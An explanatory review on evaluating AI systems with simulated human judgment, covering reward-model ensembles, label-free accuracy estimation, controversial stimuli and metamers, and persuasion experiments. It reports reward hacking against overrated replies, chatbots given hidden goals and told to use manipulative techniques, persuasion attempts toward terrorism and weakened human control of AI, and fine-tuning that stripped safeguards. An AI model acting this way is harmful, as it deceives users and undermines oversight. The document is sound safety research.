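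Ensemble members share errors because they learn from the same comparisons and have similar architectures and pretraining text. If raters slightly preferred longer summaries, every member can learn that longer is better. The comparisons limit the errors this rule can cause near the training data, but nothing limits them far from it, where the members can all extend the rule in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues think this is why ensembles underestimate their uncertainty about over-optimised replies.

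More ratings from the permitted range may weaken the warning. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier with a standard method for estimating uncertainty about its parameters. As they added familiar examples, that uncertainty shrank and the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. With unlimited permitted data, an ensemble's members could agree completely about withheld inputs even if none of those inputs had been rated.

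### Training on the failures that disagreement exposes

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used disagreement between reward models to search for errors. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, they trained a language model to find replies that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. They did this for three leading reward models, and human judges compared the replies with ordinary ones. The judges confirmed that the three models had scored the worse reply higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs. One of the three gave high scores to replies without punctuation, and another to replies with gibberish in the middle.

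The team then added about 1,000 such replies to the training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary reply. Nobody had to rate them, because the team took strong disagreement as evidence that they were bad. Chatbots trained against the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. The procedure took about three times as much computing as standard training.

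The reward model's score on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so ordinary testing would have missed most of the benefit. After two rounds, the search stopped finding errors. It could not have found replies that both reward models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, and a persuasive scam could be one of those.

They also measured the correlation between disagreement and the gold score, which was −0.05 among ordinary replies and −0.70 among the replies from the search. Strong disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but small differences in disagreement are mostly noise. Other researchers use disagreement between models to choose which inputs to show people.

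### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy on a whole set of unlabelled inputs instead of flagging individual inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed one such method, *average thresholded confidence*, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the labelled inputs. The developer finds the level that its confidence exceeds on 90% of those inputs, say 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 75% of the new inputs, its estimated accuracy on the whole new set is 75%.

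This rule often works well. For newly collected versions of a large image benchmark, the best variant's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. For online comments that people had rated for toxicity, another variant was off by about 7 points. Errors were largest when the new images included subtypes missing from the training data, such as a new breed of a familiar animal, and even the best variant was then off by 7 to 18 points on average.

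Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used many models at once. Earlier work had found that plotting models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data often gives a straight line, once a function called the probit, Φ⁻¹, rescales both. Baek and colleagues discovered that the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree often follows nearly the same line:

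Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b

Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can estimate a and b from the second equation and use them in the first. For one image dataset, the estimates from agreement were a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. They predict that a model with 90% accuracy on familiar images will have 81.4% accuracy on the new ones. The line fitted to the true accuracies predicts 80.6%.

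If the agreement rates do not fall on a line, the developer knows not to trust the estimate. Average errors were mostly about two points or less on datasets where the line appeared, and about five on two where it did not. This pattern was observed on the datasets tested, mainly images, and nobody has derived it from the way people judge messages. Five reward models that all approve of the savings message would agree perfectly about it, even if they were all wrong.

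*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that such methods take all their evidence from the model under test, which is least reliable when the data have shifted. It adds a second, more general model as a guide. The second model can reveal errors the two do not share, but it has no ratings of withheld inputs either.

### Why no method can work for every shift

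Garg and colleagues prove that these difficulties have no general solution. Even a developer who knows everything about the labelled data and exactly how often each new input occurs cannot calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs, unless further assumptions determine how people would label them.

In Zhao's proof, two populations of raters agree about every permitted message and disagree about every withheld one. Suppose a simulator labels 1,000 withheld messages "acceptable", and one population would accept them all while the other would reject them all. The simulator is 100% accurate for the first population and 0% accurate for the second. Its confidence and its agreement with other models are the same in both cases, so any method that relies on them must give the same estimate of accuracy. An estimate of 80% would be 20 points off for the first population and 80 points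 off for the second. An estimate of 50% has the smallest worst-case error, but it is still 50 points off for both.

Reweighting avoids this result only under the assumptions described earlier. One is overlap, which withheld inputs lack. Another is that people judge each input by the same rule as before, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as a common assumption in this field. That assumption may also fail if the goal is to predict exposed responses, because a manipulative message can change how its reader judges.

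Another correction assumes that a model's error rates stay the same when the share of good replies changes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) studies this correction for language models that grade replies. Suppose the grader approves 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. If it approves 55% of a new batch, the estimated share of good replies is (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 50%. Now suppose every reply in the batch is manipulative and the grader approves 80% of them. The formula then estimates that 86% of the replies are good, when the true share is zero.

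Real people are arguably less arbitrary than the two populations in the proof, and methods can do well even when their guarantees no longer hold. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that its confidence estimates remained better than the model's own token probabilities after a change of language voided the guarantee. But researchers learned this by checking answers in the new language. The closest tested equivalent of a withheld category is probably the missing image subtypes, where average errors reached 18 points even though nobody had designed the images to fool a model or a person.

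### Using a detector to abstain

A detector is more useful for deciding when not to rely on a reward model. The false alarms in the earlier example would be a serious problem if a person had to inspect possibly disturbing material after each of the 590 alarms. They matter much less if the system just discards each flagged reply and generates another. Discarding 495 of 9,900 ordinary replies wastes some computing and loses some good answers, particularly unusual ones.

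Recent methods lower a reply's score instead of discarding it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small model on familiar replies to predict features computed by a fixed network. Its predictions tend to be worse for unfamiliar replies, so the method subtracts a penalty based on the prediction error from the reward when choosing the best of n replies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward both where the model is uncertain and where human annotations are inconsistent. Neither method requires knowing whether the reward model is wrong about a reply.

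Abstaining becomes less effective as optimisation gets stronger, because a single overrated reply that gets past the detector can be enough to win. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are badly overrated and always win if the detector lets them pass. Without a detector, best-of-100 would choose such a reply 63% of the time. A detector that independently catches 95% of them cuts this to about 5%, but the figure rises to 39% with 1,000 replies per prompt and 99% with 10,000. Under these assumptions, halving the number of replies searched reduces the risk by as much as halving the detector's miss rate.

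## Images and sentences designed to make models of human judgment disagree

A detector can flag an unfamiliar input, but researchers need human answers to tell whether a simulator has predicted people's judgments of it correctly. They can collect those answers when the input is strange but harmless. For example, an image of near-random noise or a garbled sentence may be unlike anything in the simulator's training data, but it will not distress or deceive anyone.

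Testing on such inputs is meant to separate two kinds of simulator that ordinary tests can't distinguish. A simulator that judges by the same features as people should keep predicting their answers on strange inputs, while one that relies on a shortcut, such as "longer is better", should start to fail. However, two simulators may agree on most strange inputs, so researchers search for the ones on which they disagree.

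### Controversial images

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, applied this idea to neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. Many such networks are almost perfect on ordinary digits and so give nearly identical answers. The search for a controversial image has four steps:

1. Choose two models, A and B, and two digits, such as 3 and 7.
2. Start with an image of random noise.
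3. Repeatedly make small changes to the pixels that push A towards 3 and B towards 7.
4. Keep the image if the disagreement is strong enough, and show it to people.

The models give each digit its own probability, because an image might contain several digits or none. The disagreement score is the smallest of four numbers:

score = min{ P_A(3), 1 − P_A(7), P_B(7), 1 − P_B(3) }

Suppose model A gives an image a 90% probability of being a 3 and a 10% probability of being a 7, while model B gives it 80% for 7 and 15% for 3. The four numbers are 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, so the score is the smallest of them, 0.80, above the researchers' threshold of 0.75. An ordinary 3 scores close to zero, because B gives almost no probability to 7.

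If model A labels an image a 3 and model B labels it a 7, at least one of them is wrong whatever people answer, and both are wrong if people see neither digit. Researchers can search for such images without human answers, so they can try a huge number and show people only the most informative ones.

Golan and colleagues compared nine models that recognise digits. Thirty people looked at 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. A second experiment used the same kind of ratings, from 60 people, to compare seven models that recognise objects such as cats and horses in small photographs.

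Many of the controversial images looked meaningless to people, although one model confidently detected a 3 and the other a 7. This happened mostly with models that learn only to tell the digits apart. Training one of them on extra images that contained no digits did not solve the problem.

A *generative* model, which learns what each digit looks like and identifies the digit that best explains an image, predicted people's ratings best across the whole set. On the ordinary digits alone, it predicted the ratings less well than the models that only learn to tell digits apart. A developer who chose a model by its accuracy on ordinary digits would therefore have rejected the one that did best once the images became strange.

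No model in either experiment predicted a participant's ratings as well as the average of the other participants' ratings did. Disagreement between people therefore cannot explain all of the models' errors.

### Controversial sentences

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues used the same approach with text in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022). They showed 100 native English speakers pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to come across. They compared the answers with the probabilities that nine language models assigned to the sentences. The models ranged from a table of how often one word follows another to GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT.

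When the researchers randomly paired sentences from Reddit comments, they found no significant differences between the models. Even the table of word frequencies did quite well. Differences appeared when they picked pairs of real sentences on which two models disagreed, and grew when they made new sentences by replacing words one at a time. On the new sentences, the three weakest models did much worse than guessing.

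GPT-2 was the best model overall, but it still made some striking errors. It gave a higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant". All ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence.

The hardest test paired a natural sentence with an altered version of it. The researchers changed the words to lower the probability one model assigned to the sentence without lowering the probability the target model assigned to it. A target model that judged like people would have predicted their choices at least half the time, but all nine models did worse, because people kept preferring the natural sentence.

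### Inputs that a model treats as the same

A search for disagreement between two models cannot find an input that both get wrong in the same way. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used a test that needs only one model. A *model metamer* is an input that produces almost the same internal activity in a model as a natural input, although the two may look or sound completely different.

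To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a network's activity at a chosen stage while it processed a photograph. They then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Every later stage depends on the matched one, so the network also gave the two images the same label. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, such as dogs and chairs.

Metamers from the early stages of a network looked much like the original photographs. When people tried to recognize metamers from the last stages of ten standard networks, their accuracy was close to the 6% expected from guessing, and many of the images resembled noise. Results were similar for speech recognition networks, where people tried to identify a word from 793 possibilities.

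*Adversarial training* made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than natural images. In this training, developers change images slightly in ways that would make the network mislabel them, then train it to give the original labels.

Other networks were also poor at recognising the metamers that people could not recognise, so much of the problem comes from quirks of individual networks. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, matched an image to several networks at once. For some groups of networks, this produced clear, recognisable images even at late stages. But they judged the images with other networks and automatic measures of image quality, so the improvement still needs to be tested with people.

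Developers could try something similar with a reward model by searching for text that it treats as equivalent to a good reply. If people judged the text to be nonsense, the developers would have found an error, even if every other reward model made the same one.

### Changing what people report seeing

Models can also predict people correctly on unusual inputs. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used networks to design small changes to photographs of animals. Online participants saw each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories.

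Image changes designed by a standard network had almost no effect on people, although they completely changed the answers of similar networks. Changes of the same size designed by an adversarially trained network did affect people, and at the largest size in the main tests, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers tried to make one animal look like another, such as a dog like a frog, people chose the intended animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

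The adversarially trained network predicted a human reaction that most researchers did not expect, because they assumed that people's perception was stable under such small changes. But it did not simulate people exactly, since people typically needed changes about twice as large as a similar network did to be equally affected.

For much smaller changes, a network can predict the direction of the effect but badly overestimate its size. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered copies of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which picture of an omelette looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 256, people chose the intended picture 52% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. A network that was not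 used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. A developer using that network to simulate people would have correctly predicted that the changes influence them, but would have overestimated how often they choose the intended picture by 33 percentage points.

The answer options people are given also affect how well they appear to agree with models. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported that people could anticipate the labels that networks gave to images made to fool them. A reanalysis with new experiments, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), found that this agreement was weak and partly came from educated guesses. For example, someone who has to choose between two labels for an orange pattern may pick the one they associate with the color orange. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell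 to near chance.

A simulator can improve on strange inputs if developers train it on people's answers to them. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from 246 people to almost 20,000 ambiguous digits. Training on these answers raised the networks' accuracy on held-out ambiguous digits by about 20 points and hardly changed it on ordinary digits. The correlation between one network's uncertainty and the variation in people's answers rose from 0.08 to 0.74.

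Wei and colleagues then tuned networks to 18 individual people and designed images that two of these people should read differently, such as a 3 for one and a 7 for the other. The share of images on which the pair split between the two intended digits, in either order, rose by only 3 percentage points. Among those images, the share on which each person saw the digit intended for them rose by 12 points. The networks could therefore predict differences between individuals, but this was difficult even for digits and required hundreds of answers from each person.

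### Newer language models and reward models

GPT-2 is very old, and newer language models handle many difficult sentences far better. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (2026) tested people and models on questions about deliberately confusing statements. When people could not easily reread the statements, they were less accurate than a range of models. Two of the newer models, o1-mini and GPT-5, made no mistakes.

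That is impressive comprehension but a poor prediction of what people do. If people misunderstand a sentence 20% of the time, a simulator that always reads it correctly will mispredict those responses. The same work reports a closer match on grammaticality, where GPT-4o's judgments agree well with those of ordinary speakers. Neither result rules out controversial sentences for these models, because the researchers did not search for sentences on which the models would fail.

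Golan and colleagues found it puzzling that GPT-2 failed on their sentences when an earlier study had found that it predicted brain responses to language almost perfectly. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026) casts doubt on part of that earlier finding. The earlier researchers had shuffled the data before splitting them into training and test sets, which can put neighbouring pieces of the same text in both. When the 2026 team kept neighbouring pieces in the same set, models of GPT-2's type no longer predicted brain responses consistently better than other language models.

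Some failures can be found without searching for inputs that make models disagree. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared ten language models with published experiments on people. Where the human study had found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. In one task, people switched between a sure option and a risky one depending on whether the question mentioned gains or losses, while simulated people often chose the sure option both times.

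The closest counterpart to controversial images for reward models comes from Bukharin and colleagues, who searched for replies on which two reward models strongly disagree. Their results show why language models cannot replace people in the final step of confirming errors. For one of the three reward models they tested, people confirmed an error in 83% of the pairs, but a language model with 405 billion parameters did so in only 24%. When the researchers tried to fool another reward model by swapping words for synonyms, people confirmed an error in about 20% of pairs, while a different language model reported one in 56%. The first language model thus missed many real errors, and the second probably reported many false ones.

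Researchers can also choose the unusual feature themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared ordinary replies with versions altered in one respect, such as added jargon or vagueness. The four reward models it tested preferred the altered replies more often than people did. The mismatch was smallest, at about 15%, for replies with more structure, such as lists. This approach shows what caused an error, but it finds only the errors that researchers thought to look for.

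Two models can be about equally accurate and still have different weaknesses. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used a small and a large language model to predict which of two arguments people would rate higher. The two models had similar accuracy when their answers did not depend on which argument came first. But the small model was most often undecided about the arguments' logic, and the large one about their rhetoric. Pairs in which a badly reasoned argument has the better rhetoric would be natural places to look for controversial inputs.

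Such pairs might also be hard to interpret, because people may disagree about them too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that the scores of reward models and language-model judges matched average human ratings much less closely for replies on which the raters disagreed. Researchers need several ratings of each input, as in both sets of experiments by Golan and colleagues, to tell whether a model is wrong or people disagree about the answer.

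Unlike a search through images of digits, a search through text can produce harmful content. The search that produced the sentence about beheading an antelope was not designed to find violence, and a search through long replies could produce encouragement to self-harm. Researchers would have to screen the results before anyone rated them, so the inputs with the most dangerous disagreements would again be withheld from raters.

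### Inferring accuracy on withheld inputs

A failure on a harmless but unusual input is strong evidence that the simulator's ordinary accuracy hid an error, but weak evidence about how common such errors are, because the researchers went looking for them. If a reward model badly overrates one unusual reply in 10,000, a search through a million replies could return only the 100 errors, even though the model is right about 99.99% of the replies. Those errors still matter if developers train a chatbot against the reward model, because training also searches for high scores.

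A pass is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a simulator is reliable on withheld messages. If a reliable simulator would pass the unusual test 90% of the time and an unreliable one 30% of the time, a pass raises that chance to 75%:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If both would pass 60% of the time, the chance stays at 50%, however hard the test was. The value of a pass therefore depends on whether the test requires the same abilities as judging the withheld messages.

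Feather and colleagues found that even two tests on images can measure different abilities. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that best resisted small misleading changes did not reliably have more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31, which could be due to chance). In another comparison, two networks resisted such changes equally well, but people recognised the metamers of one much more easily. Success on one kind of strange image therefore does not guarantee success on another, and it gives even less reason to trust a simulator's predictions about a scam.

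Manipulative messages affect people in ways that these test inputs do not. The savings message works by making its reader afraid of missing out, and a chatbot can build trust over weeks before giving harmful advice. Someone who looks at an ambiguous digit for a moment has no reason to trust or fear it. That person's exposed response is also normally the same as their considered judgment, so the test cannot show whether a simulator would predict one in place of the other.

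*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) asked 66 people which emotion ambiguous faces showed, but not what they felt themselves. In *L-WISE* (2024), people learned unfamiliar categories from images that a network had chosen and enhanced, and they then did better on unaltered images. The effect lasted beyond the altered images, but it concerned learning rather than trust. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether subtle changes to a photograph could make a politician look more trustworthy.

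Researchers could design harmless inputs that more closely resemble the withheld ones. For example, they could write messages offering a free sticker, add a false deadline to some and a false claim about many happy customers to others, and look for versions where two simulators predict different acceptance rates. Participants would agree beforehand to some concealment and learn about the tricks afterwards. If a simulator's predictions became worse with each added trick, that would be a good reason not to trust it on the savings message. If they stayed accurate, the developer would still have to assume that people respond to these tricks the same way when their savings are at stake.

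## Persuasive chatbots tested on real and simulated people

Google DeepMind has run experiments much like the sticker test, in which a chatbot tried to talk real people into choices that could cost them a small bonus at most. Other researchers have studied persuasion towards violence and terrorism, using language models to simulate the users.

| | Little to lose | A lot to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | Researchers can measure changes in beliefs and choices | Researchers usually may not run the test |
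| Simulated people | Researchers can compare the simulation with real people | Researchers can run the test but have no people to compare it with |

Developers most need to know how a chatbot affects real people with a lot to lose, such as someone deciding whether to move their savings, but they can seldom test this directly.

### Invented funds and supplements

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The chatbot, Gemini 3 Pro, tried to influence participants' choices about investments, health or public policy.

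In the finance experiments, people believed they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, both invented, and divided it again after talking to the chatbot. They could then stake a $1 bonus on their strategy, believing the bonus might double or halve. In the health experiments, people chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleep aid that could leave them groggy and a slower one with less risk. They could give up part of a bonus for a trial supply.

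The policy experiments used real proposals, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition or donate part of a $3 bonus to a fictitious campaign group. They had to stay in the browser window so that they could not look the group up.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

- *Told to manipulate*: the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.
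- *Hidden goal only*: the chatbot had the same kind of goal, but its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent facts.
- *Cards*: people read a set of cards that favoured one side and did not talk to a chatbot.

The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided information. At the end, everyone watched a video and read a text explaining the deception, then took a required quiz on it.

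The table shows two of the outcomes. "Changed sides" is the share of people who ended up leaning towards the option that the chatbot or the cards promoted, among those who at first leaned away from it.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
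| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot changed what people said much more than what they did with their money. In the finance experiments, it raised the share who changed sides by at least 27 percentage points but the share who staked their bonus by only 8 to 10. The differences in donations and supplement trials could have been due to chance. Even a simulator that predicted people's stated beliefs perfectly could therefore overestimate how many would act.

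### More manipulation without more effect

The researchers also counted how often the chatbot used any of eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They used a language model to identify the techniques, after comparing its labels with several thousand human annotations. They did this only for the policy conversations, because they had checked the language model only on conversations of that kind.

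The chatbot used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when it was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. Across all three subjects, only three of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference.

The individual techniques were not consistently related to persuasion either. People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it blamed another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Still, a developer could not judge the effect of manipulative replies by counting them.

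Results on one subject were also a poor predictor of results on another. When the subject was investments, a chatbot with only a hidden goal was far more persuasive than the cards, but when it was supplements, the chatbot was no better than the cards at getting people to change sides. Akbulut and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that people may have found the health cards unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Safety training may also have made the chatbot stiffer on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Results also varied by country, with India differing significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

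The team also generated policy conversations in which a language model played the participant. Its instructions described someone who knew a lot or a little about the subject and was easy or hard to convince. The chatbot used manipulative techniques in 64.5% of its replies to these simulated users when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal. Both figures are more than twice as high as with real people.

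A developer relying on the simulated users would have correctly concluded that the instructions increased manipulation, but would have badly overestimated how common it was. An unrealistic user can change the results even when a test measures the chatbot's replies, because the chatbot responds to what its user writes.

The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues chose milder outcomes for these experiments because researchers cannot justify inflicting real harm on participants. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, King (2026) cautions that they do not necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory. The company was still exploring how to test more serious situations ethically, such as conversations about deeply held personal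 beliefs.

### Counting attempts to persuade

The Attempt to Persuade evaluation, by Kowal and colleagues, covers subjects that nobody could responsibly test on the public, including torture, mass murder and joining a terrorist group. It has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a chatbot to persuade its user of a statement.
2. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out rating their agreement with the statement between 0 and 20 out of 100.
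3. The two models talk for three rounds.
4. GPT-4o also serves as the evaluator, labelling each of the chatbot's messages as an attempt to persuade or not, and a separate check identifies refusals.

There are 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. They range from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories, arguments for weakening human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone would condemn.

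If the researchers had instead counted how often the simulated user changed its mind, the result would have depended on how well GPT-4o imitates someone open to recruitment. GPT-4o's safety training might keep it from ever agreeing to join a terrorist group, which would make every chatbot look harmless. An attempt to persuade is a feature of the message itself, so people can recognise one without being its target, much as an expert can identify a scam letter addressed to someone else.

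Three researchers labelled a sample of messages to check the automated evaluator. The evaluator's labels matched their majority verdict 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on the most harmful category. The sample deliberately included many borderline messages and left out obvious refusals, so agreement across all messages is probably higher. This check still requires people to read harmful messages, but only a few informed readers are needed.

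GPT-4o tried to persuade the user of 59 of the 100 most harmful statements, but it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion on roughly 30% of the statements. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, it attempted persuasion on 93% to 100% of them, depending on the type of harm. These models came out in 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about later models, but the difference between GPT-4o's willingness to persuade and its willingness to help is a good reason to test for both.

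The choice of simulated user still affects the result somewhat. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o as the user, GPT-4o's refusals in the first round fell from 28% to 19%, and its attempts to persuade rose from 64% to 71%. This change is modest, but both users were language models, and Google DeepMind's comparison suggests that real people could make a larger difference. The simulated users also all started out firmly opposed to the statement, and someone already half convinced might get a different reply.

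### What a count of attempts leaves out

For a chatbot with a harmful goal, the missing quantity is the second factor in this equation:

share of users persuaded = share who receive an attempt × share of those who are persuaded

If 59% of users receive a persuasion attempt and we don't know how often attempts succeed, the share persuaded could be anywhere from 0 to 59%. Reducing attempts to 1% of users would lower the maximum to 1%, however easily people are persuaded. A low count therefore limits how many people could be persuaded, even without human data. A high count shows that a safeguard is failing, but not how many people would be affected.

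The count also gives weak and strong attempts at persuasion equal weight. Kowal and colleagues tried to measure strength by telling chatbots how hard to persuade and asking the evaluator to infer the setting. On a 100-point scale, the evaluator did about as well as guessing and picked 85 far too often.

The equation also assumes that people are influenced only by attempts that the evaluator would count. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in simulated everyday conversations where the chatbots had no instruction to persuade anyone. They found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69% of replies. Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health.

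Such techniques are often what a user needs. Counting all of them would give nearly every chatbot the same score, which is a good reason to count only attempts to promote a specific harmful statement. But that narrower count could miss a chatbot that encourages a distressed user to carry out their own bad plan. Poungpeth and colleagues did not measure whether any of the techniques changed anyone's mind.

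### A simulated person with explicit beliefs

Estimating how many people an attempt would persuade requires a simulated person whose beliefs change the way real people's do. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built one in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* and compared it with people on harmless topics. They call their framework PersuasionTrace.

In the main experiments with people, GPT-5 argued for or against a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" over four turns. Participants rated their agreement before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end. In a group of 84 people who discussed the social media statement, about half hardly changed their ratings, ending an average of 4 points out of 100 closer to GPT-5's side. The others ended about 44 points closer, after moving a long way early in the conversation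 and then drifting partly back.

The simulated person stores its beliefs in a *Bayesian network*, a set of statements linked by probabilities. For example, believing "short-form feeds reduce attention span" can make it more likely to believe "social media are making people stupid". The team built networks for 27 topics. The related beliefs came from one language model and the probabilities from another, not from a survey of real people.

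After each message from the persuader, the simulator takes three steps. A language model splits the message into separate claims and scores each one. A fixed formula then updates the beliefs, and a language model writes a reply that fits them. For each claim and each belief it bears on, the formula is:

force: f = (φ / 3) · r

direction: u = 2(p − 0.5)

if u is positive, multiply the odds of the belief by 1 + f·u

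if u is negative, divide the odds by 1 + f·|u|

Here r is the claim's relevance to the belief and p is how far the claim supports the persuader's side, both from 0 to 1. The claim's rhetorical strength, φ, depends on how much the claim uses logic, emotion or the speaker's authority, and on which of these the simulated person responds to.

Suppose the simulated person thinks there is a 40% chance that short-form feeds reduce attention span. A supportive claim has f = 0.5 and p = 0.9, so u = 0.8 and the multiplier is 1.4. The odds rise from 0.67 to 0.93, which raises the probability to 48%. If the person gives the social media statement a 70% probability when the attention belief is true and 30% when it is false, their belief in that statement rises from 46% to 49%.

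The team compared this simulator with two others. One was a plain language model instructed to play the person. The other was a language model that also received a description of the belief network but did not use the formula.

### Human-likeness and prediction error

GPT-5.4 read conversations together with the changing belief ratings and scored how human the person seemed, from 0 to 100. The belief network averaged 81.3, real people 80.0, the plain model 64.7 and the model with the description 64.2.

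GPT-5.4 rated the belief network about as convincing as real people, but GPT-5.4 is itself a simulator of human judgment and may make the same mistakes about people as the language models that built the network. Real people scored only 80, so a simulator that scored 95 would fit GPT-5.4's model of a person better than real people do.

In a second test, Moore and colleagues started each simulator with beliefs that a real person had reported and ran the conversation. They then compared the simulator's final beliefs and the changes along the way with those of people who had started from similar beliefs. On a 100-point scale, the average error was 14.3 points for the belief network and 14.5 for each of the other two simulators. Using other people's outcomes as the prediction gave an error of 15.1.

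The 17-point lead in human-likeness over the plain model shrinks to about a quarter of a point when measured against what people reported. The test covered only the social media statement, and the researchers call the result a pilot signal.

A simulator with a lower average error also doesn't necessarily vary as people do. Suppose three people's final ratings are 20, 50 and 80. A simulator that always answers 50 has an average error of 20 points, while one that gives the same three ratings equally often, but at random, has an average error of about 27. The first simulator has the lower error even though it never gives a rating of 80, and the person who ends at 80 may be the one a developer is most worried about.

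### Yielding to repetition

The simulators differed most clearly when the researchers replaced GPT-5 with a program that repeated one sentence every turn, stating only that the proposition was true or that it was false. The belief network moved 7 points less than it did in response to GPT-5's arguments, while the plain model moved 8 points more and the model with the description moved 10 points more. In one conversation about internet censorship, the repeated sentence shifted the plain model's belief by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments shifted it by less than one point.

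This changed which persuaders looked dangerous. The team ranked the repeating program against five language models by how far each moved the simulated person. The program came second of six with the plain model, first with the model that had the description, and last with the belief network. Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked much less persuasive with the belief network than with the other two simulations. A company using plain simulated users to find its most manipulative chatbot could easily pick the wrong one. If it trained a chatbot to persuade such users, the chatbot might learn to repeat itself because repetition earns a high score, like the replies that reward models overrate.

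No real people received the repeated sentence, however, so the human ranking is unknown. The belief network resists repetition partly by design, because a bare assertion contains little logic, emotion or authority, which makes φ low and keeps the multiplier close to 1. People probably resist repetition better than the plain model does, but researchers could easily check this, since reading "This proposition is true" four times would not harm participants.

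The plain models also tended to be easier to persuade in one direction than the other. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, the model with the description moved 92 points when the persuader argued in favour and not at all when it argued against, although the model started equally opposed to the persuader's position both times. On average, the two directions differed by 8 points for the belief network, 15 for the plain model and 24 for the model with the description. The difference could be more extreme for a safety-trained model on harmful subjects, where it might accept any argument against violence and none in favour of it.

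Moore and colleagues did not try to model some of the most important factors in serious manipulation, such as trust built over a relationship or a threat to someone's identity. Their formula would therefore treat the tenth week of conversations with a trusted companion much like the first message from a stranger.

### Persuading people of conspiracy theories

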